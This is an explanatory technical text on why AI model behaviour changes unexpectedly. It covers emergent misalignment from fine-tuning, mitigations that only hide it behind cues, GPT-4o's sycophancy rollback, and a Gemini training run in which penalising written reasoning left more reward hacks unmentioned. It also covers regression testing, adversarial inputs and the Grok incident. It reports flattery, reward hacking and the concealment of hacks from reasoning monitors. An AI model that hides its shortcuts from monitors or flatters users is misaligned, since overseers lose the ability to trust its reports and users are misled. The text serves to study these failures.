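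In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster then had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common in a given model.

Leading language models did poorly when asked directly. On a test set where half the cases were failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, both close to chance. Chen and colleagues did better with a two-step method. A language model inspected the data and rated how consistently and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the failure usually was and how prone the model already was to it. This method was right 69.7% of the time on stronger models and datasets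 it had not seen before. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it did not, the method would assign the higher probability to the case where it emerged about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models asked directly.

So the spread is partly predictable, but an error rate of 30% is far too high for approving a training set without testing the trained model. Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to delete suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

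An engineer who could forecast the overall rate would still not know which behaviours would change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets. They measured eight behaviours separately and left out test questions on the subject of the training. Models with nearly the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so they may need quite different safeguards.

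### Mitigations that hide the effect

The simplest remedy is further training on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Developers can also mix harmless examples into the original training set. Both remedies suppress misalignment on ordinary test questions, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that it can still appear in contexts that resemble the harmful training data.

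The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless chat in various proportions, then asked them the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
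| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The toy model explains this pattern. Adding harmless answers on other subjects pushes a towards zero, so b must rise to 1 to fit the coding examples. Harmful answers then disappear for ordinary questions but remain for questions that look like code.

An ordinary topic can also act as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Training on harmless chat after the insecure code reduced misalignment more than mixing the two. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was near zero on plain questions and 0.41% with the Python format.

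Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave only when told to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This reduced misalignment when there was no system prompt, but harmless prompts, such as one telling the model to be truth-seeking, brought it back.

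A second test trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same format as those answers, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing, seven of ten models made the claim at most 1% of the time. Adding that prompt back during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%, and models made the claim at substantial rates even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

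A test may therefore find no misaligned answers only because the tester didn't guess the right cue. Nadaf proposes a check that doesn't require guessing the cue. The tester adds the persona subspace back in increasing amounts and measures how much it takes to make the model favour misaligned answers again. If a repair has removed the tendency, it should take more than it did before the repair. Nadaf tried this on a model whose weights had been edited to remove the subspace, and the tendency returned at the same amount as in the unedited model.

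## Updates to ChatGPT and Gemini that changed more than was intended

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on deliberately harmful data. Commercial developers change their models for ordinary reasons, such as making answers more helpful, and test each new version before release. Some unintended changes still get through, and OpenAI and Google have published accounts of three.

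Reward signals, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, contributed to all three. Developers usually combine several signals, such as ones for correctness, safety and user satisfaction, and give each a weight.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and the next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy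 in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

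A calculation with invented numbers shows how two acceptable changes can combine badly. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.4 lower on user feedback. If user feedback has a share w of the total weight, the frank answer's lead is

lead = 0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

One change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08, so training still favours frankness. Two such changes raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then wins by 0.04. Each change reduces the frank answer's lead by 0.12, and these effects add up, unlike the damage from masking the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. An engineer who tested each change separately and checked only whether the frank answer still won would have approved both, but could have predicted the reversal by measuring how much each one reduced the lead.

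OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no results for versions of the update with one change left out, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

### Why the flattering version passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI runs each new version on fixed sets of prompts, and the results for this update generally looked good. It also runs A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. The users who got this update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. The company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good test results, and it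 decided to launch the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this particular change because one of its measures was how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same signal that training had just begun to reward. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then scores well on a test based on their ratings.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would give interactive testing more weight in the final decision and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

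Under the new rules, OpenAI could have blocked the April update because testers felt uneasy about it. Whether the rules work well in general depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no figures for that.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and its successors

OpenAI undid the GPT-4o update within days by restoring the old version, but another unintended change lasted through several models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not look especially alarming at the time. GPT-5.4 then brought an even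 bigger increase, and the company investigated again.

The words were concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that used neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers with either word.

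OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions rose with the prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A variant of the toy model for insecure code shows what this implies. Let

log(mention rate) = a + bt,

where t is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. If training raises a by Δa and b by Δb, it multiplies the mention rate by exp(Δa) without the prompt and by exp(Δa + Δb) with it. Nearly equal proportions mean that Δb is close to zero, so the model had learned almost nothing specific to the Nerdy personality. It had learned to mention goblins more often everywhere. The words remained much rarer without the prompt only because they had been rarer to begin with.

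The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The reward for that personality had influenced GPT-5.5's training data, which resembles the problem of undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

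OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the habit. OpenAI did not report a training run without the reused examples, so it is uncertain how much of GPT-5.5's increase they caused.

Creature words are harmless, and a program can count them. If a reward for one personality had made the model slightly more agreeable everywhere, the change would have been much harder to notice and trace.

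### A penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this text for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

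Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. A developer who monitored only those words would have thought the model had improved greatly. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. In that case, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. The 61% fall in hacking words therefore greatly overstates the decline in openly mentioned hacks. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to suspicious features rather than confirmed hacks.

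Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Hacking words stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A model can avoid such a penalty by hacking less or by writing about hacking less, and this one mostly wrote about it less. Dragan and Popa used the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, training had acted on the signal that developers would have used to check the result.

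### Correct answers that an update loses

A test of correctness would probably have missed the flattery and the goblins, because an answer can contain either and still be right. An average can also hide changes in correctness itself. Suppose that a developer runs an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
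| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But the new version gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and the average conceals this because 50 others have become right. Researchers call the 30 cases negative flips and the 50 cases positive flips. For N test cases,

negative flip rate = (number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / N.

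This definition, from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), gives 3% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of questions the old version answered correctly, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. Here that gives 3/8, so three in every eight of the new version's errors are on questions the old version answered correctly.

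With accuracy of 90% before the update and 92% after, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 8%. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, it would be about 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%. A customer who relies on answers that have become wrong will find the new version worse, even if its average accuracy is higher.

### Negative flips in real updates

Real updates can have much higher rates of negative flips, which are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that accuracy on one multiple-choice test rose only from 72.74% to 72.91% between Llama 1 and Llama 2, while 10.27% of the answers became newly wrong. Negative flips were generally more common when the overall improvement was small.

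In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. A grade was correct if it matched a person's. They used the same prompt and changed only the model version. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of the grades went from correct to wrong, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

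Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that cannot be right given their accuracy figures. Accuracy fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other, so on each set GPT-5 Mini must have misgraded more than a third of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The figures fit if 28.0% is a share of all cases, which would mean GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

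The move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed 21.8% of the grades from wrong to right, but also changed 6.7% from right to wrong. The number of regressions also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked the models to grade each passage against a list of questions, the switch to GPT-5 Mini made only 11.5% of the grades newly wrong, and overall accuracy rose. A developer therefore can't measure an update's regressions once and assume the result holds for every application.

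Some flips would happen without an update, because a commercial model may answer the same question differently on another run. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times on one set of queries and found that overall accuracy hardly varied. Individual grades could still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel between runs as they do between versions. Running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs would give a baseline.

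### Limiting the losses

Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one approach, which is to look for the best new model whose negative flip rate is at most a chosen value. This limit is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the developer adds a distillation term to the loss, which penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes using weights between those of the old and new models.

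*MUSCLE* instead trains a compatibility adapter, a small addition to the new model. In the Llama example, the adapter reduced the negative flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 had raised accuracy on the HellaSwag test by more than eight points and made only 3.09% of answers newly wrong. With the adapter, that share rose slightly, to 3.33%.

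A developer could also keep the old model running and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify those questions. They studied open models with seven to nine billion weights on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, focusing mainly on five updates within model families. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

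The best signal depended on the task. For multiple-choice questions, it was the new model's confidence in its answer. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped. Sheng and Lu tested the confidence signal on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When they included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, the signal ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random other question 82–85% of the time. Developers usually can't apply this restriction in real use because they don't know the right answers in advance. Without it, the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong.

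Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they reported had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test, or three of its 164 problems. Sheng and Lu had also chosen the signal after seeing the results.

### Regression suites

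Most organisations that use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can test each new version before adopting it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a small, fixed set of tests that covers core tasks and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the documents the model consults change. An answer's wording may differ, but a new factual error or a weakened refusal counts as a failure.

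Such a suite can test behaviour that accuracy scores don't measure. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Claude models keep the small tests that programmers embed in Python code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. The code could be correct either way, but a company that relied on those tests would have lost them by upgrading from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also found formatting failures, such as explanatory text where the prompt had asked only for code.

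Automated tools can search more widely. *Alteron* (2026) describes one that alters labelled examples in set ways and checks whether each new version of a text classifier handles them as well as the previous version did. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

Tests that require a language model to repeat its earlier answers exactly work poorly. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studied AI agents that update their own stored skills instead of their weights, and compared tests that stored exact past outputs with tests that checked whether an output met the requirements for a correct one. When the researchers reworded the tasks and added old ones, the pass rate fell by 26.2 points with exact matching and by 5.8 points with the more general tests. In a separate trial with 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits, the general tests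 missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly reversed 8% of the harmless ones.

Past behaviour can also be wrong. When the researchers deliberately recorded faulty outputs as correct, the tests blocked 31% of genuine fixes. Letting the system retire outdated tests cut this to 8%, but also let slightly more regressions through.

A regression suite covers only what somebody thought to include, and even if 1,000 tests all pass, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests only after the GPT-4o rollback. Developers can search more broadly by comparing everything two versions write, without choosing in advance what to look for. Comparing the frequency of every word would have picked out "goblin" in GPT-5.1. Somebody would still have had to decide that the difference mattered, and in November 2025 OpenAI had the 175% figure and saw no reason for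 alarm.

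## Changing the input: prompt wording, server load and the Grok incident of July 2025

Staying on one version of a model avoids regressions from updates, but the same weights can still give a very different answer when the input changes. The input includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, the layout of the text and everything earlier in the conversation. On a shared server, the number of other people's requests can also affect the answer.

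### How one token affects the rest of the text

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Replacing the fifth token of a prompt leaves the activations for the first four unchanged, but it can alter those of every token that follows. In the first layer, attention heads can carry information to later tokens directly from the replaced one. In higher layers, they can also carry it from other tokens whose activations have already changed.

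Text generation gives small changes a second way to spread. A language model writes one token, adds it to the text and processes the longer text to choose the next. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest logit, and the two leading candidates have logits of 5.00 and 4.99. Lowering the first by 0.02 makes the model write the second instead, and from then on it continues a different text. A tiny numerical change usually has no visible effect, but when two candidates nearly tie, it can change a word and then everything after it.

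### Many small changes that add up

The clearest account of how small changes add up comes from research on images, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, whereas replacing a word changes its whole numerical code.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that such changes to pictures of handwritten digits reduced model accuracy to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but model accuracy was still 51%.

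Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a weighted sum is enough to produce this contrast. Let the sum have n inputs and weights of average size m. Someone moves every input by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term then pushes the sum the same way:

shift = ε × m × n.

If each of 1,000 inputs moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of 0.1, the total shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. If the steps had random signs and all the weights were of size 0.1, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to n and the random shift only to √n. Testing a model with random noise can therefore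 make it look much safer than it is.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network by calculating how its loss would respond to each pixel, then changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increased the loss. With changes of 0.25, one digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Training the same kind of network on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training it on images with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 91%.

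The sum explains why a model with many inputs can be fragile, but it may not fully explain fragility in deep networks. Many deep networks are linear only within small regions, and a neuron switches on or off at the boundary between two regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial step crosses more of these boundaries than a step in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around the input.

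### Multiplying the worst case of each layer

Engineers can also ask how far any small change could possibly shift the output. Suppose that layer k never makes a change more than Lₖ times as large. If ‖r‖ is the size of a change r to the input x, a network with n layers satisfies

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ × ‖r‖.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix and then replaces negative results with zero, Lₖ can be the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. This is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and replacing negatives with zero never increases a distance. An engineer can measure each layer separately and multiply the results to get the product-of-norms bound, which holds for every input. This is a rare case where modular reasoning about a network is valid.

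The limit is usually very large. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their product is about 790,000, so a change of size 0.001 in the input would be allowed to shift the output by up to 790.

The bound is so loose because it is calculated as if every layer hit its worst case at once. Suppose that one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can double a change, so the bound for the pair is 4. But for positive inputs the second layer undoes the first, so the true factor is 1. After ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million, while the true factor is still 1.

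*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calculated that AlexNet's convolutional layers alone could amplify a change in the input by a factor of at most 2,510. The largest factor it measured around 500 sample images was 1.44, but that figure covers only those images. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that calculating the exact factor for all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks in general.

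Standard self-attention, used in transformers, has no finite limit, over all possible inputs, on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, imposed such a limit by changing the design and restricting the weights throughout training. With a bound below 10, their model of 145 million weights predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the model was operating far from the worst case that bound allows.

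A small bound is useful when engineers can get one. Newhouse and colleagues trained an image classifier with a bound of 15.2. It matched the 45% accuracy of another classifier with a bound of about 7,600, and it resisted adversarial changes better. A large bound means that this method can't rule out fragility, but the network may still be robust. Proofs that cover only a limited region of inputs can be much tighter.

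### Prompt formats and the scoring of answers

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used rules to generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt, which differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. On 53 tasks, with ten random layouts for each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

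A prompt layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so changing the layout could change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different layout.

Those models are now old, and later work disputes how much of the variation came from the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed the variation to the scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Many tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options or search its text for a fixed pattern. These methods can mark a right answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. With these methods, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation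 of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is strong evidence that average accuracy can be stable, but individual answers were less so. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, with all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and for the other 27% they were right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 48% of the questions had such mixed results. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others in the average, as they do when a developer updates a model.

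Tests from 2026 also find large effects from scoring. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, which covers 140,000 answers from four models, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) attributes much of the difference in accuracy between formats to whether a program could parse the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two ways of scoring a multiple-choice test on computer security:

| Model | Options ranked by probability | Written answer scored |
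|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

Either model can look far better than the other, depending on the method. On another security test, ten models answered the same questions with no examples, with four examples or with step-by-step reasoning. The choice of method changed scores by up to 40 points, with a median change of 7, partly because the scoring program read only the final answer line.

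One can fairly call such effects artefacts when testing what a model knows, but they matter more to an engineer whose software reads the answers. If a reworded prompt makes the model write "The answer is B" where the software expects "B", the software may fail even though the model was right.

Prompt sensitivity seems to decline as models improve. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less of it in larger models and in nearly all the instruction-tuned ones, but more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still react strongly to phrasing, the requested output format, the order of turns in a conversation or the tools available.

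### Answers that depend on other users' requests

Sometimes the answer changes even though the prompt is identical. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York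 City". More differences appeared later, and the most common complete answer occurred only 78 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a network's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. It then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

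A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the chip's processing units can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some units would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several units and combine the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

Thinking Machines found that when a language model generates text, running exactly the same batch again gives exactly the same numbers. This rules out the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. The numbers change only because the batch size changes with how many other people are using the server at that moment. No text leaks from one user to another, but the load on the server is still an input to the calculation, and users can't see or control it.

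The rounding errors probably mattered so rarely because, unlike an adversarial change, they are not aligned with the weights. But they were enough to change the choice of token when two tokens were nearly tied. They may also explain some of the inconsistent answers that Hua and colleagues found, since half of the answers that people graded came from GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the terms of each sum are added in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new one. When a developer counts negative flips between two versions of a model, the fix would remove those caused only by server load.

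Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two round numbers differently. In one run that did not correct for this, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when Thinking Machines either made the two programs' results identical or used a standard statistical correction.

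### Grok's 16 hours

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the chatbot began adding discarded instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The underlying language model stayed the same.

The update was active for 16 hours. Gold reported for CNN, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July, xAI stopped Grok's account from replying.

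The block contained eleven instructions. After experiments that removed parts of it, xAI blamed three, which Willison (2025) quotes in full:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the response engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

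According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values. The instruction about tone and context made it match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing or answering responsibly. xAI deleted the added instructions, removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

This account may be incomplete, because xAI had also edited Grok's public system prompt a few days earlier. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the edit told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI later removed that instruction from Grok 3's prompt, according to The Decoder. The company published no figures from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed or whether each worsened the other's effect.

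Musk also blamed the model. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but had found "too much garbage" in the foundation model. This is compatible with xAI's statement that the update was independent of the model. The added lines may have set off the behaviour, while the model's training determined what those lines would produce, so another model might have responded quite differently.

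### Why a system prompt is not a separate module

A system prompt's tokens enter the same sequence as the user's, and the same attention heads process both, with no interface to limit which replies an instruction can affect. The prompt still resembles a module in that it is a distinct piece of text, which developers can change without retraining the model and restore to its old wording within minutes.

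The harm depended on the combination of a hateful thread and the instruction to reflect a post's tone. In a friendly thread, the same instruction would produce a friendly reply, so someone who tested it only on ordinary posts would probably have approved it. xAI said in its statement that it evaluates changes to the account before release, but it did not explain why its tests missed this problem.

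The *New York Times* measured side effects more directly by testing past versions of Grok's system prompt on 41 political questions, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke". By 11 July, the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third of the questions, roughly 14, had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). That is a small number, and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same prompt. Even so, the result suggests that editing a prompt to shift one set of opinions can move others in the opposite direction.

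Reading the system prompt isn't a sufficient check either. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then made the prompt public. But a published prompt doesn't include text that other code adds before the input reaches the model, and the harmful lines in July came from such code.

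xAI made further changes to the prompt within days, after two problems with Grok 4, the next version. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and could find the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked for the opinions of xAI or Musk. Willison notes that one new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". That line, too, became part of the input for questions unrelated to surnames or Musk. A developer who adds such a line needs to rerun the whole regression suite, including hostile conversations, on the complete text that the model receives.

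## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Formal verification goes further than a regression suite by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks, and the best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Engineers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, possibly too much for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, as a potential replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver for checking properties of such networks and tested it on an early prototype of these 45 networks.

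### What the networks compute and what they should never do

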